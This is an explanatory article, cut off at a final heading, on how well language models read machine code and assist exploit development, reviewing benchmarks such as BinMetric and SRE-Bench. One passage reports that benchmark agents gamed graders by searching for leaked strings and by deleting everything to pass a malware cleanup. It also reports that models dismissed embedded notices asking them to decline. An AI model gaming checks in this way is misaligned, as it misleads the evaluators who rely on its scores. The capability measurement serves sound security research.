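# Can large language models reliably reason about machine code and CPU microarchitecture for exploit development?

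## What machine code, microarchitecture and exploit development are

Exploit development means turning a flaw in software into control that an attacker should not have. Most such flaws arise in source code, the text that programmers write, but an attack takes place inside a running program. Processors run machine code, the bytes that a program called a compiler produces from the source. Someone who writes an exploit often has to work out what certain bytes make a certain chip do, and sometimes how long the chip takes to run them. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write ordinary source code fluently. Whether they can reason as well, and reliably, about machine code and the chips that run it is a separate question, and the answer affects how much they can help an attacker.

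### From source code to bytes and back

Programmers write operating-system kernels mainly in C. A compiler translates C code into assembly, a text with one processor instruction per line. An assembler encodes each line as bytes, and a linker joins the pieces into a finished program, the binary. Most commercial software ships only as a binary.

Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022), a guide to the chip designer's 64-bit instructions, shows the C statement `if (a == 5) b = 5;` compiled into three instructions: compare register W0 with 5, skip the next instruction if they differ, and put 5 into register W8. (A register is one of a few dozen storage slots inside the processor.) The variables a and b have become W0 and W8. The condition is also reversed, because the compiled code tests whether to skip the assignment.

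Disassemblers and decompilers reverse this process. A disassembler turns bytes back into assembly, which is fairly mechanical because each instruction has a fixed encoding. A decompiler tries to produce something like C. It starts from the disassembly, finds where functions begin and end, infers variables and their types from how the code uses them, and builds a graph of all the jumps. According to *Refining Decompiled C Code with Large Language Models* (2023), it then matches that graph against templates for loops and branches and prints the C structure that fits. This step can fail when the program computes a jump's destination only while running, and the decompiler may then miss part or all of a function.

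Decompiled code differs from the original source. Variable names, function names and comments are mostly gone, loops have become jumps, and a data structure may appear only as arithmetic on addresses, as *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (2026) describes. Optimisation obscures the source further. *SoK* (2026), an evaluation of language models at recovering source code, notes that compilers copy one function into the body of another, unroll loops and delete code that has no effect. Decompiled code is therefore full of invented types such as `undefined4`, invented names such as `uVar1`, and `goto` statements. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) points out that the placeholders are useful because they show where the analysis has failed.

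A tool cannot recover comments, because they leave no trace in the bytes. Types do leave some trace, because a type has to fit how the data is laid out in memory, so *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) argues that types should in theory be easier to recover than names. In practice, even leading commercial decompilers tend to infer wrong types. *Refining Decompiled C Code with Large Language Models* cites a finding that experienced analysts need between 90 minutes and 8 hours to repair decompiled code until it compiles again. Compilers can attach debugging information that records names and types. *STRIDE* (2024) shows one function decompiled with and without this information, and in the version without it, the parameters are named just `a1` and `a2`. Vendors usually remove debugging information before release, which leaves a stripped binary. Some also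 obfuscate the code, transforming it so that it behaves the same but is harder to analyse.

Different C programs can compile to the same assembly, as *DIRE* (2019) notes, so a decompiler often cannot determine which one was the original. It can only aim to produce readable code that behaves the same way as the assembly.

### One comparison in three instruction sets

The loss that matters most for what follows is signedness, meaning whether a number may be negative. In C, signedness is a property of the variable, but in a processor it depends on the instruction. A register holds bits, and as RISC-V's *RV32I Base Integer Instruction Set, Version 2.1* explains, various instructions interpret those bits as signed or unsigned integers. For example, a signed instruction treats thirty-two ones in a row as −1, while an unsigned instruction treats them as 4,294,967,295.

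Here is a function that looks up an entry in a table of sixteen, numbered 0 to 15:

```c
int lookup(int *table, int i) {
    if (i < 16)
        return table[i];
    return 0;
}
```

A compiler typically inverts the check, jumping past the lookup if i is greater than 15. The table below shows that jump in the three instruction sets relevant here: x86-64, which Intel and AMD chips run; AArch64, Arm's 64-bit instruction set, used in nearly all phones and in Apple's computers; and RISC-V, an open standard.

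| Instruction set | Comparison | Jump if `i` is a signed `int` | Jump if `i` is an `unsigned int` |
|---|---|---|---|
| x86-64 | `cmp esi, 15` | `jg fail` | `ja fail` |
| AArch64 | `cmp w1, #15` | `b.gt fail` | `b.hi fail` |
| RISC-V | part of the jump (`a5` holds 15) | `blt a5, a1, fail` | `bltu a5, a1, fail` |

When i is −1, the x86-64 `cmp` instruction subtracts 15 from it and records facts about the result, −16, in one-bit flags. The zero flag is 0, the sign flag is 1, the overflow flag is 0 and the carry flag is 0. *Jcc—Jump if Condition Is Met*, the page of Intel's manual on conditional jumps, gives the rules. `jg` ("greater", for signed numbers) jumps if the zero flag is 0 and the sign and overflow flags are equal. Here the sign and overflow flags differ, so the processor does not jump. The index passes the check, and the program reads the four bytes just before the table. `ja` ("above",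 for unsigned numbers) jumps if the carry and zero flags are both 0. They are, so the processor jumps, and the index, which is 4,294,967,295 when read as an unsigned number, fails the check.

In machine code, the short form of `jg` begins with the byte 7F and the short form of `ja` begins with 77. The two differ in a single bit, as do their counterparts on AArch64 and RISC-V, and everything else in the comparison is the same.

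MITRE, an American non-profit, lists this well-known bug as *CWE-839* in its catalogue of software weaknesses. The entry describes code that checks a value against a maximum but not a minimum, and one of its examples is an array lookup much like the one above. The fix is to test for `i >= 0` too or to declare the variable unsigned. Read as unsigned, every negative index is larger than any sensible bound, so a single unsigned comparison checks both limits. A compiler will therefore often produce the same machine code for both fixes, and an analyst who finds `ja` in a binary knows that the check is sound but can't tell which fix the programmer used.

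Only some instructions indicate whether a number is signed. An `add` doesn't, because addition works the same for signed and unsigned numbers. Comparisons do, and so do loads that widen a small value. In an example from Arm's guide to the 64-bit instructions, `LDRB` loads the hexadecimal byte 8A and fills the rest of the register with zeros, giving 138, while `LDRSB` fills it with copies of the byte's top bit, giving −118. Anyone reading the code has to collect these hints and remember them where signedness matters.

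Translating code between processors creates more opportunities for error. When x86-64 subtracts, it sets the carry flag if it had to borrow. AArch64 subtracts by adding the inverted number plus one, so a carry means that it didn't have to borrow. Princeton University's course notes *ARMv8 Condition Flags* work through this on four-bit examples. Intel's "above" therefore requires a carry flag of 0 and Arm's "higher" a carry flag of 1, so a translation that copies the flag test literally inverts it. RISC-V has no such flags and compares two registers within the jump itself. It offers only "less than" and "greater or equal", so "greater than" becomes "less than" with the operands swapped, which is why 15 comes first in the last row of the table.

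### What the instruction set leaves open

An instruction set defines what each instruction does and which bytes represent it in memory. How a chip carries out those instructions is its microarchitecture. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2019), an introduction to the company's processors, says this includes the length of the pipeline, the number and size of the caches, and how many cycles each instruction takes. A pipeline is the assembly line on which a processor handles several instructions at different stages of completion, and a cycle is one tick of the processor's clock. The guide compares two Arm designs, the Cortex-A53 and the Cortex-A72, which run the same binaries unmodified. The A53 has an eight-stage pipeline and runs instructions strictly in order, while the A72 has at least fifteen stages and runs instructions out of order when their inputs are ready. So even a complete knowledge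 of the instruction set isn't enough to work out how long a piece of code takes to run.

Adding eight numbers shows the difference. One program adds the second number to the first, then adds each remaining number to the running total. This takes seven additions, each waiting for the one before. Another program adds the numbers in four pairs, then adds the four sums in two pairs, then adds the last two sums. It also makes seven additions and gets the same total, but the first four additions don't depend on each other, nor do the next two. If an addition takes one cycle and the chip can perform four at once, the first program takes seven cycles and the second takes three. On a chip that performs one addition at a time, both take seven. The lecture slides in NC State's *Cortex A72 Microarchitecture* (2025) list out-of-order Arm cores that can dispatch from three to ten operations per cycle,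 depending on the design.

Memory causes much larger differences in timing. Main memory is slow compared with the processor, so chips keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories close to the core. The A72 has 32 kilobytes of first-level data cache and up to 2 megabytes at the second level. A load takes a few cycles if its data is in the first level, but it has to wait for main memory if it misses every cache. The instruction and the value it returns are the same in both cases. *ARM CORTEX-A · PRESENTATION 06*, a set of undated slides by Lynskey, gives 200 cycles for a miss that goes to main memory. That is a round number for illustration rather than a measurement, but the order of magnitude is about right.

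Conditional jumps cause a different sort of delay. To avoid waiting for the result of each comparison, the processor predicts it and carries on. The RISC-V manual advises programmers to assume that the first time a processor reaches a jump, it will predict that a backward jump will be taken and a forward jump will not. Backward jumps usually close loops, and loops usually repeat. After the first time, the processor uses past outcomes to make its predictions. A wrong prediction wastes time, so Arm's guide to the 64-bit instructions recommends replacing small unpredictable branches with instructions that select one of two values without jumping.

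Speculative execution means running ahead on a guess. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and the state defined by the instruction set is unchanged, but traces remain elsewhere in the processor. Suppose the lookup function uses the correct, unsigned jump. After many calls with valid indexes, the processor predicts that the jump to `fail` will not happen. If the next index is far outside the table, the processor may perform the forbidden load before the comparison has finished. It then discards the loaded value, but the load has already changed the cache, and a program can detect that change by timing its own later loads. Someone could read every instruction of the corrected function without error and still miss this leak. When information leaks through how a computation runs, rather than through its output, engineers call the path a side channel. The Spectre attacks,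 which researchers disclosed in 2018, combine this kind of leak with speculation.

### How an exploit comes together

Developing an exploit usually takes several steps. The attacker finds a flaw, then an input that triggers it, which may at first only crash the program. They then build primitives, which are reusable building blocks for the attack, such as the ability to read or write memory at an address they choose. Modern systems also have mitigations, defences that make flaws harder to exploit, and the attacker must get past these before they can control the program. Many systems place code and data at random addresses, and recent Arm chips have instructions that protect against return-oriented programming, in which the attacker strings together fragments of code already in the program.

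The flaw in the lookup function is the missing check for negative numbers, and any input that makes i negative triggers it. An attacker who can choose i freely has a reading primitive. With a signed 32-bit index and four-byte entries, it reaches readable memory up to 8 gibibytes below the table. This might reveal one of the randomised addresses, but the attacker would need a second flaw to take control of the program, because the function never writes anything.

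The stages make different demands, roughly as follows.

| Stage | Source code | Machine code | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | very useful | necessary if there is no source | for flaws in the chip itself |
| Trigger it | useful | useful | if the flaw depends on two things happening at once |
| Build primitives | some help | usually necessary | sometimes |
| Defeat mitigations | some help | usually necessary | sometimes, to leak addresses |
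| Gain control | little help | usually necessary | rarely |

Machine code matters more in the later rows of the table because the source code does not determine where things are in memory. The distance between variables depends on the compiler, and what sits beside the table in memory depends on the running system. This is true even for open-source targets such as the Linux kernel. Many other exploits require no knowledge of machine code. In another of MITRE's examples, a web shop checks only that a customer orders no more than ten items, so an order for −3 items produces a negative price and a credit to the attacker's account. Some tests of language models score the stages separately, so an attempt that stops halfway still earns some points.

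### What "reliably" means

Language models generate text partly at random, and the same model can solve a task once and fail it the next time. Researchers therefore run each task repeatedly. The common measure is pass@k, which *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) took over from earlier work and applied to a set of programming problems called HumanEval: a problem counts as solved if at least one of k attempts passes the tests. To estimate it, a researcher makes n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the c successes. The formula, which *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment* (2025) writes out, is

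pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain only failures. The researcher then averages over the problems. With three successes in ten attempts, pass@1 is 30%. There are 210 ways to pick four attempts out of ten, and 35 of them contain no success, so pass@4 is 83%.

The same model can therefore score 30% or 83% on the same task, depending on k. Neither figure measures reliability in the everyday sense. That is closer to outcome consistency, which *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines as whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails when it repeats a task. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a command line or a debugger. A stricter measure, pass^k, requires success in all k attempts. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives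 the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials, so its pass@8 is 100% and its pass^8 is 2.2%. The two measures do differ, but ten trials are too few to estimate pass^8 precisely. An agent with a true success rate of 80%, independent on each attempt, would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time.

An average over many tasks also hides whether a model has some chance of solving every task or reliably solves only some of them. A model with a 50% chance on every task has the same pass@1 as one that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. With four attempts, the first reaches 94% and the second stays at 50%. Real sets of tasks fall somewhere in between, and *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), an analysis of repeated security assessments, proves that calculating from average difficulty overstates the gain from further attempts. A wide gap between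 pass@1 and pass@4 therefore suggests that success depends on luck, while a narrow gap suggests a fixed boundary between what the model can and cannot do. Recent models show both patterns. On one group of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, the share that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved at least once in three attempts equalled the share it solved all three times. GLM-5.3-Flash was erratic on the same group.

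A high pass@4 is useful only if one can tell which of the four attempts worked. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that, with enough samples, at least one answer was correct for more than 95% of mathematics problems. The usual ways of selecting the correct answer, such as taking the most frequent one or having a second model score the candidates, stopped improving before 100 samples and stayed well below that level. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) formally proves that more attempts make a correct answer more likely to appear but do nothing to make it recognisable.

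How much repeated attempts help depends on the task. If a model gives four different explanations of a stretch of assembly, the reader has to find the right one by running the code or redoing the analysis. A finished exploit can largely be checked by running it on a test machine and seeing whether it gives control. An attacker with a private copy of the target can try as often as the budget allows, so pass@4 or even pass@100 is a fair measure of the danger. However, this check works only on a finished exploit, and *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* also shows that a test of finished outputs does not necessarily help in choosing between half-finished ones. On someone else's machine, a failed attempt may crash the program and alert its owner, so pass@1 is the better measure there.

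## Reading assembly code without running it

The most direct way to test whether a language model understands machine code is to give it assembly, or a decompiler's C-like version, and ask what the code does. The model can't run anything, so a correct answer has to come from reading the code, or from memory if the model has seen the program before. A later section covers agents that can check their guesses with decompilers and debuggers.

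Four studies from 2025 and 2026 tested models this way. Their newest models date from mid-2025 and many date from 2023, so the scores below are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. The studies also cover mostly x86. Two used only x86-64, while the other two added ARM and MIPS, an older instruction set, but showed the models only decompiled code. None included RISC-V.

### Ordinary binaries

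For *BinMetric*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 questions about 20 open-source C projects, including OpenSSL, SQLite and FFmpeg. They compiled the projects for x86-64, stripped the binaries and processed them with IDA Pro, a commercial disassembler and decompiler. They then gave the questions to twelve models from 2023 and early 2024, with one worked example in each prompt.

| Task | Questions | Measure | Average of 12 models | GPT-4 |
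|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct a function call from assembly | 70 | text overlap | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| Turn a function's assembly into C | 250 | code similarity | 22.1 | 26.0 |
| Recover a function's name, parameters and types | 250 | text overlap | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| Summarise a function in English | 250 | text overlap | 23.3 | 23.3 |
| Say what kind of algorithm it is | 80 | correct answers | 53.2% | 83.8% |
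| Write an assembly program from a description | 100 | assembles | 22.3% | 11% |
| The same programs | 100 | passes its tests | 0.8% | 1% |

Only the last three rows count right and wrong answers. The others score the model's text from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the original source, so a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. For example, if the table lookup from the previous section is compiled with the correct `ja`, a decompilation that declares `i` as signed brings the bug back but would still score almost 100, because it differs from the right one by a single word. A correct decompilation with different variable names would score lower. IDA Pro, which professionals rely on, scored only 18.6 for decompilation.

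The models did worst on two tasks that demand precision. To reconstruct a call, a model has to work out which registers hold the arguments and then name a function that appears in the assembly only as a label like `sub_5F57E`. Some of that information is missing from the assembly. Still, IDA Pro scored 8.5 and only GPT-4 beat it, and Shang and colleagues found few of GPT-4's answers useful when they read them.

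The models did worse at writing assembly. On average, 0.75% of their programs worked, or about nine in 1,200 attempts. Some may have failed because the task called for Intel's notation, while the GCC compiler expects a different one by default. But notation can't explain all the failures, because 68% of the programs from CodeLlama-7B, a small model, did assemble, and almost none of those ran correctly.

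GPT-4 did far better at classifying algorithms, getting 67 out of 80 right. It chose from a list of categories, and the code came from a collection of standard algorithms. A reader can recognise a sorting routine from its overall structure while misreading one of its comparisons, so mistakes that would make a decompilation wrong can still leave the classification right.

To exclude questions the models might have seen in training, the researchers searched Google for the decompiled text and removed anything they found. This rules out copies of the questions, but not the source code of OpenSSL or SQLite, which a model trained on public code has very probably seen. A model may therefore recognise a famous function without reading it closely, an advantage it would lose on closed-source software.

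### Optimisation and processor family

*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Shang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found that optimising a binary made almost no difference to how well models named and summarised its decompiled functions, although one would expect optimised binaries to be harder to read. The study tested 16 models, released between November 2022 and January 2024, on 2,000 functions. Each function came in seven builds: x86-64 at four levels of optimisation, and 32-bit x86, ARM and MIPS without optimisation.

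Names were scored word by word. If the original is `getUserMessage`, the guess `get_message` scores 100% for precision, because both of its words are right, and 67% for recall, because it contains two of the original's three words. The F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 20.7 out of 100 without optimisation and 20.8 at the highest optimisation level. Text-overlap scores for summaries were 17.7 and 17.4 respectively.

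The way the researchers chose functions weakens this result. They could match 93,348 functions to their source code in the unoptimised x86-64 binaries but only 43,504 in the most optimised ones, because the compiler had inlined many of the others into their callers. The test used only functions that appear in all seven builds, so it left out many of those that optimisation changes most. Guesses at names may also rely on clues that survive optimisation, such as error messages.

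The average F1 score was 20.5 on 32-bit x86, 20.7 on ARM and 24.6 on MIPS. Shang and colleagues attribute the higher MIPS score to its simple instruction set. That seems doubtful, since ARM follows similar design principles but scored about the same as x86, and the models were given decompiled code rather than the instructions themselves. Because they saw only decompiled code, the similar scores on ARM and x86 also don't show that these models could read ARM assembly as well as x86 assembly.

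ChatGPT wrote the reference summaries from the source code, and three experts checked them. ChatGPT also came first in the test, but some of its lead may come from its answers matching the style of the references.

### Obfuscated code

Obfuscation removes the familiar shapes that help a reader with ordinary code. In March 2025 three researchers at Promon, a Norwegian security company, tested how well models cope. Tkachenko, Suskevic and Adolphi (2025), in *Deconstructing Obfuscation*, used a single small C function, which divides its input by four and applies one of four short formulas depending on the remainder. They compiled it with Obfuscator-LLVM, a compiler that offers three kinds of obfuscation:

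- *Bogus control flow* adds branches that the program never takes. Each depends on a condition whose outcome is fixed but not obvious, which engineers call an opaque predicate.
- *Control flow flattening* cuts the function into blocks and puts them inside a loop. A state number decides which block runs next, so the layout no longer shows the order.
- *Instruction substitution* replaces a simple operation with a longer equivalent, for example a − (−b) instead of a + b.

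The researchers gave eight models the x86-64 assembly and rated how much help each one needed. A 0 means none, a 2 means significant hints about structure, a 4 means extensive work by an expert, and a 5 means errors too deep to correct. A dash means the model produced nothing useful or, in the last column, that the researchers excluded the model because it had done poorly.

| Model | Flattening | Bogus control flow | Substitution | All three |
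|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0–1 | 0 | 1–2 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0 | 1–2 | 4 | 5 |
| o1 pro | 0 | 3 | – | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1–2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4 | 4 | – |
| Grok 2 | 1–2 | – | – | – |
| o3-mini-high | – | 4–5 | – | – |

Control-flow flattening was the easiest technique, with seven of the eight models rated at level 2 or better. These ratings contradict the study's abstract, which calls bogus control flow the easiest. All five models tested on the three techniques combined failed.

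The opaque predicate in the test multiplies a whole number by the one just below it and checks whether the product is even. One of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so the check always succeeds. GPT-4o treated failure as possible and based its explanation of the program on a branch that never runs.

Tkachenko and colleagues call this *predicate misinterpretation*, the first of five error patterns. In a *structural mapping error*, the model recovers the right pieces but puts them in the wrong places. Grok 2, for example, recovered all four formulas from the flattened code but attached three of them to the wrong remainders. In *control flow misinterpretation*, the model gets the overall structure wrong, as when DeepSeek R1 wrapped a function that runs once in a loop that runs ten times. *Arithmetic transformation errors* are wrong formulas, and every model that gave an answer on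 substituted instructions made them. *Constant propagation errors* are numbers that a model miscopied or made up. DeepSeek R1's answer on the combined version included DEADBEEF and CAFEBABE, hexadecimal numbers that programmers use as placeholders, though neither appeared in the assembly.

The researchers propose that four abilities explain the results. Reasoning depth is drawing logical conclusions, such as that a condition always holds. Pattern recognition is seeing the simple structure or operation behind a complicated one. Noise filtering is ignoring code that has no effect. Context integration is connecting related pieces of code that lie far apart. Bogus control flow would then mainly test reasoning depth, while substitution would mainly test pattern recognition and flattening would mainly test context integration. The terms are useful, but the researchers derived them from the same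 results they are supposed to explain, which cover only one function and eight models, and didn't measure the four abilities separately.

The ratings may overstate the models' ability. Quarkslab, another security company, had already published an analysis of this function, so the models may have seen it in training. The researchers also judged answers largely by reading them. Claude's rating of 1–2 on substitution looks too generous. Its solution drops the function's large constant, and for an input of 0 it returns −6, whereas the original function returns twice that constant, truncated to 32 bits. The researchers acknowledge that nobody had verified the solution for all inputs.

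*Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tested the problem on a much larger benchmark, BinDeObfBench. It contains 2,092 C and C++ solutions to programming problems, obfuscated with all 63 possible combinations of six techniques, for x86-64, 32-bit x86, ARM and MIPS. The models saw decompiled text and had to return a cleaned-up version. According to the study, reasoning ability and specialised training matter more than model size.

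The main evidence for this is a score for how well the output preserves the program's meaning. On code obfuscated with a single technique, ChatDEOB, a small model the researchers trained on pairs of obfuscated and clean code, scored 78.2%. With all six techniques at once, it fell to 58.3%, while DeepSeek-R1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, reached 62.9%. ReCopilot, a small model with broad training in binary analysis but none in deobfuscation, fell from 74.2% to 54.6%. Five worked examples in the prompt raised CodeLlama from 68.2% to 72.9% but DeepSeek-R1 only from 69.7% to 70.3%.

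These percentages measure how similar two texts are, not whether the code still works. Decompiled text usually can't run, so the researchers combined how close a small language model places the two texts with how far their parameters, global variables, function calls and return values overlap. Obfuscation leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, so a true measure of meaning would give the obfuscated code 100% before any cleanup. This one gave it between 61% and 86% on x86-64, depending on the technique. On four of the six techniques, DeepSeek-R1's cleaned-up version scored lower than the code it started from. The lower score doesn't show whether the model broke the program or rewrote it correctly in an unfamiliar style.

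The evidence that reasoning helps is suggestive at best. DeepSeek-R1 led ChatDEOB by less than five points under the heaviest obfuscation, and on flattened code GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, beat DeepSeek-R1 by 78.2% to 72.2%. D810, an older rule-based tool, restored the text of flattened functions far more faithfully than any of the models, although it can't handle combined obfuscations. The evidence for training on the exact task is stronger, at least when the obfuscation is mild. On a separate set of obfuscated malware, ChatDEOB again preserved meaning best by this measure.

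BinDeObfBench also tested whether symbol names help. DeepSeek-R1 scored 70.1% on binaries that kept their names and 69.7% on stripped ones, and the researchers conclude that the model infers what code does from how the code executes. But the test programs are solutions to programming exercises, which tend to have short, uninformative names. Stripping would probably lower the score more on a large commercial program, where a name like `verify_signature` reveals much about what the code does.

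DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.3% on ARM, about the same as on x86-64, while CodeLlama did noticeably worse on ARM. The researchers suspect that CodeLlama was trained mostly on x86 code. Yet when Shang and colleagues tested the same 70-billion-parameter CodeLlama on naming functions, it scored 25.2 on ARM and 24.9 on x86-64. Unfamiliarity with a processor may matter little when a rough idea of the function is enough, but more when the model has to reproduce the details.

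### Why step-by-step tracing is fragile

To find out exactly what a piece of assembly computes, a reader without a debugger has to trace it by going through the instructions in order and keeping track of every relevant register, flag and memory location. Each step is easy, but one mistake can make all the later steps wrong. For example, if a reader mistakes Arm's signed load `LDRSB` for the unsigned `LDRB`, a negative value becomes positive in the trace. The next comparison may then give the wrong result and send the rest of the trace down a path the processor doesn't take.

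If a model tracks each instruction correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, it tracks n instructions in a row correctly with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per instruction | 10 instructions | 100 instructions | 1,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A model's chance of tracing code correctly depends on the expected number of errors. When that number is one, the trace has no errors about 37% of the time, whether the model traces 100 instructions at 99% accuracy per instruction or 1,000 at 99.9%. To trace code ten times as long with the same chance of success, a model has to make a tenth as many errors per instruction. Loops make this harder because a ten-instruction loop that runs a hundred times takes a thousand steps to trace.

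These accuracies are assumptions, since none of the four studies measured errors per instruction. One observation from the Promon study is consistent with them: DeepSeek R1 failed to simplify the substituted operations inside the assembly, but correctly simplified similar expressions when Tkachenko and colleagues gave it those on their own.

The formula underestimates the chance of a correct result when a model can catch its own mistakes. If the model rechecks its work and fixes nine in ten errors, 99% accuracy per instruction becomes 99.9%, and the chance of tracing 100 instructions without an error rises from 37% to 90%. Some errors also don't affect the result, such as a wrong value in a register that the program overwrites before reading.

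Errors also aren't really independent. A model that misunderstands an instruction will tend to misunderstand it every time, including when it checks its work. Average accuracy can hide this pattern too. Suppose a model traces 99% of programs perfectly and gets every instruction wrong in the rest. If the programs are equally long, its accuracy per instruction is 99%, but it also completes 99% of its traces, which is more than it would complete if its errors were independent.

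The biggest exception is that a good reader can skip some of the tracing by recognising what the code does. Someone who recognises a loop that adds up a list can replace thousands of steps with one. Trying numbers can't prove that the opaque predicate's product is always even, however many a reader tries, but one line of reasoning can. Compilers reuse the same patterns, so recognising them helps a lot with ordinary code and probably explains much of GPT-4's success at classifying algorithms.

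Pattern recognition is less dependable for finding flaws, which are often small departures from a familiar pattern. A model that identifies a table lookup with a bounds check and checks no further will miss a `jg` that should have been a `ja`.

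## Reverse engineering whole programs: SRE-Bench

The tests in the previous section gave a model one function and no tools. SRE-Bench gives agents whole programs, which can have thousands of functions. Like a human analyst, an agent has to find the few that matter, but it can also run the program and watch it in a debugger. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) present SRE-Bench in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* as the first reverse-engineering benchmark with programs that are both realistic in size and unseen by any model in training.

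In the August 2026 version of the paper, the best of five models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, fully solved less than a third of the binaries. The revised version, out by the start of October, adds six models and a second set of runs, done inside OpenAI and Anthropic with the models' safeguards switched off. In those runs, OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra solved 260 of the 262 binaries at least once in four attempts. The results below come from the revised version, which left Sol's results in the original test unchanged.

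### The programs and the grader

Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from private specifications. The programs average 16,900 lines of C, C++, Rust or Go and fall into five domains.

| Domain | What the agent gets besides the binary | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Network protocol (4 programs) | Five partial recordings of network traffic | Write a client that takes a server through every stage of an encrypted protocol |
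| Game (4) | The player's manual | Trigger six hidden behaviours that give no visible sign |
| File format (4) | Six archives and their passwords | Write a decompressor that restores the files byte for byte |
| Malware (4) | Nothing | Write a tool that removes six kinds of infection and leaves the user's own data alone |
| Firmware (3) | Access to an emulated chip | Take control of the device in six steps |

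The malware is a harmless imitation and the chip is fictional. An automatic grader marks each binary's six tasks as done or not done, so scores run from 0 to 6. A model has fully solved a binary if it completes all six. Spence and colleagues left out exploit development because they wanted to measure only whether an agent can work out what a program does.

SRE-Bench has 16 builds of each of the 16 programs outside the firmware domain. Eight builds have no added protection and cover every combination of three choices: whether the compiler optimises the code, whether the binary keeps its names or is stripped of them, and whether it uses static linking, which copies outside libraries' code into the binary. The other eight are all optimised, stripped and statically linked, and each adds a different set of protections. The firmware has its own protections, so its three programs come only in an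 optimised and an unoptimised build. That makes 262 binaries and 1,572 tasks.

The protections combine 44 mechanisms, more than half of which have no public implementation. Some are familiar kinds of obfuscation, such as control-flow flattening and opaque predicates. Others keep the program encrypted in memory and decrypt a small piece at a time. Still others move important logic into bytecode that a custom interpreter inside the program executes, so a disassembler shows the interpreter but not the logic.

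The protected programs are designed to use the result of a debugger check to calculate the key for decrypting the next piece of code, which makes the protections hard to remove. If a debugger is present, the key is wrong and the program fails without an explanation. An ordinary program that resists analysis exits if it finds a debugger, and an analyst can defeat that check by changing a single conditional jump, but the protected programs have no such jump.

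The researchers also tried using hidden notices in the programs to ask automated analysts to decline the job. Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed the notices in a single step, and in one configuration the notice helped an agent find the protected code.

To find loopholes, the researchers let agents attack unfinished versions of the benchmark. One agent found the trigger for a hidden game behaviour by searching for readable text in a binary that still contained the behaviour's internal name. The researchers removed the name and added an automatic check for similar leaks. The malware grader also penalises tools that simply delete everything, another shortcut the agents found.

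### Results with and without safeguards

In the public setting, eight models worked through a command line with the free decompiler Ghidra, the debugger GDB and several other analysis tools. They had up to 500 steps and six hours per binary and received no feedback on their scores. The table shows all but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which averaged 0.08 on protected binaries.

| Model | Fully solved, as a share of graded binaries | Average score on protected binaries (0–6) |
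|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.3% | 5.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 2.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 26.9% | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8% | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.9% | 0.02 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0.00 |

Astra's 82.3% covers only 181 of the 262 binaries. Most models had some runs that the grader could not score, either because the model refused the task as a security risk or because the run exceeded the amount of text the model can handle. The researchers exclude these runs from the averages, and many of Astra's binaries are missing because it refused them. Astra fully solved about 149 binaries, or 57% of all 262, which is still nearly twice Sol's result. If it had also solved every missing binary, the figure would be 88%. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the public leaderboard, counts ungraded runs as zero, so its scores are slightly lower than the paper's for models that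 refused tasks or exceeded their text limits.

Sol earned partial credit on 133 of its 254 graded runs, more than half, although Spence and colleagues say that partial credit is the exception. It earned all six points on 80 runs and none on 41. On the games, it found an average of 3.57 of the six hidden behaviours but never all six. The share of fully solved binaries therefore understates how much Sol worked out, but even a mostly complete answer is useless for some purposes, such as restoring a damaged archive.

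In the unconstrained setting, OpenAI and Anthropic removed both the budget cap and the safeguards. Five models each attempted every binary four times. The last column shows what pass@4 would be if a model had the same chance of success on every binary and its attempts were independent.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@4 if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 99.98% |
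| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% | 96.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% | 95.5% |

These results depend heavily on how long a model reasons. Sol's pass@1 was 5.8% at its medium reasoning setting and 55.8% at its maximum. But more reasoning didn't close the gap between OpenAI's two generations of models. Astra reached 72.2% at its medium setting while writing about a seventh as much text as Sol did at its maximum.

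Scores also depended on how the task was worded. Adding one sentence about how the grader marks the malware cleanup raised Opus 5.5's pass@1 from 76.3% to 82.1%. If the sentence affected only the malware tasks, which make up about a quarter of the binaries, it raised the pass rate on them by about 24 percentage points. Some failures that look like errors in reading code therefore probably came from misunderstanding the instructions. The same sentence raised Mythos 5.1's overall score by less than one point. The researchers report this comparison only for Anthropic's two models, so the gap between Astra and Opus 5.5 may partly reflect different prompts.

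### Choosing among attempts

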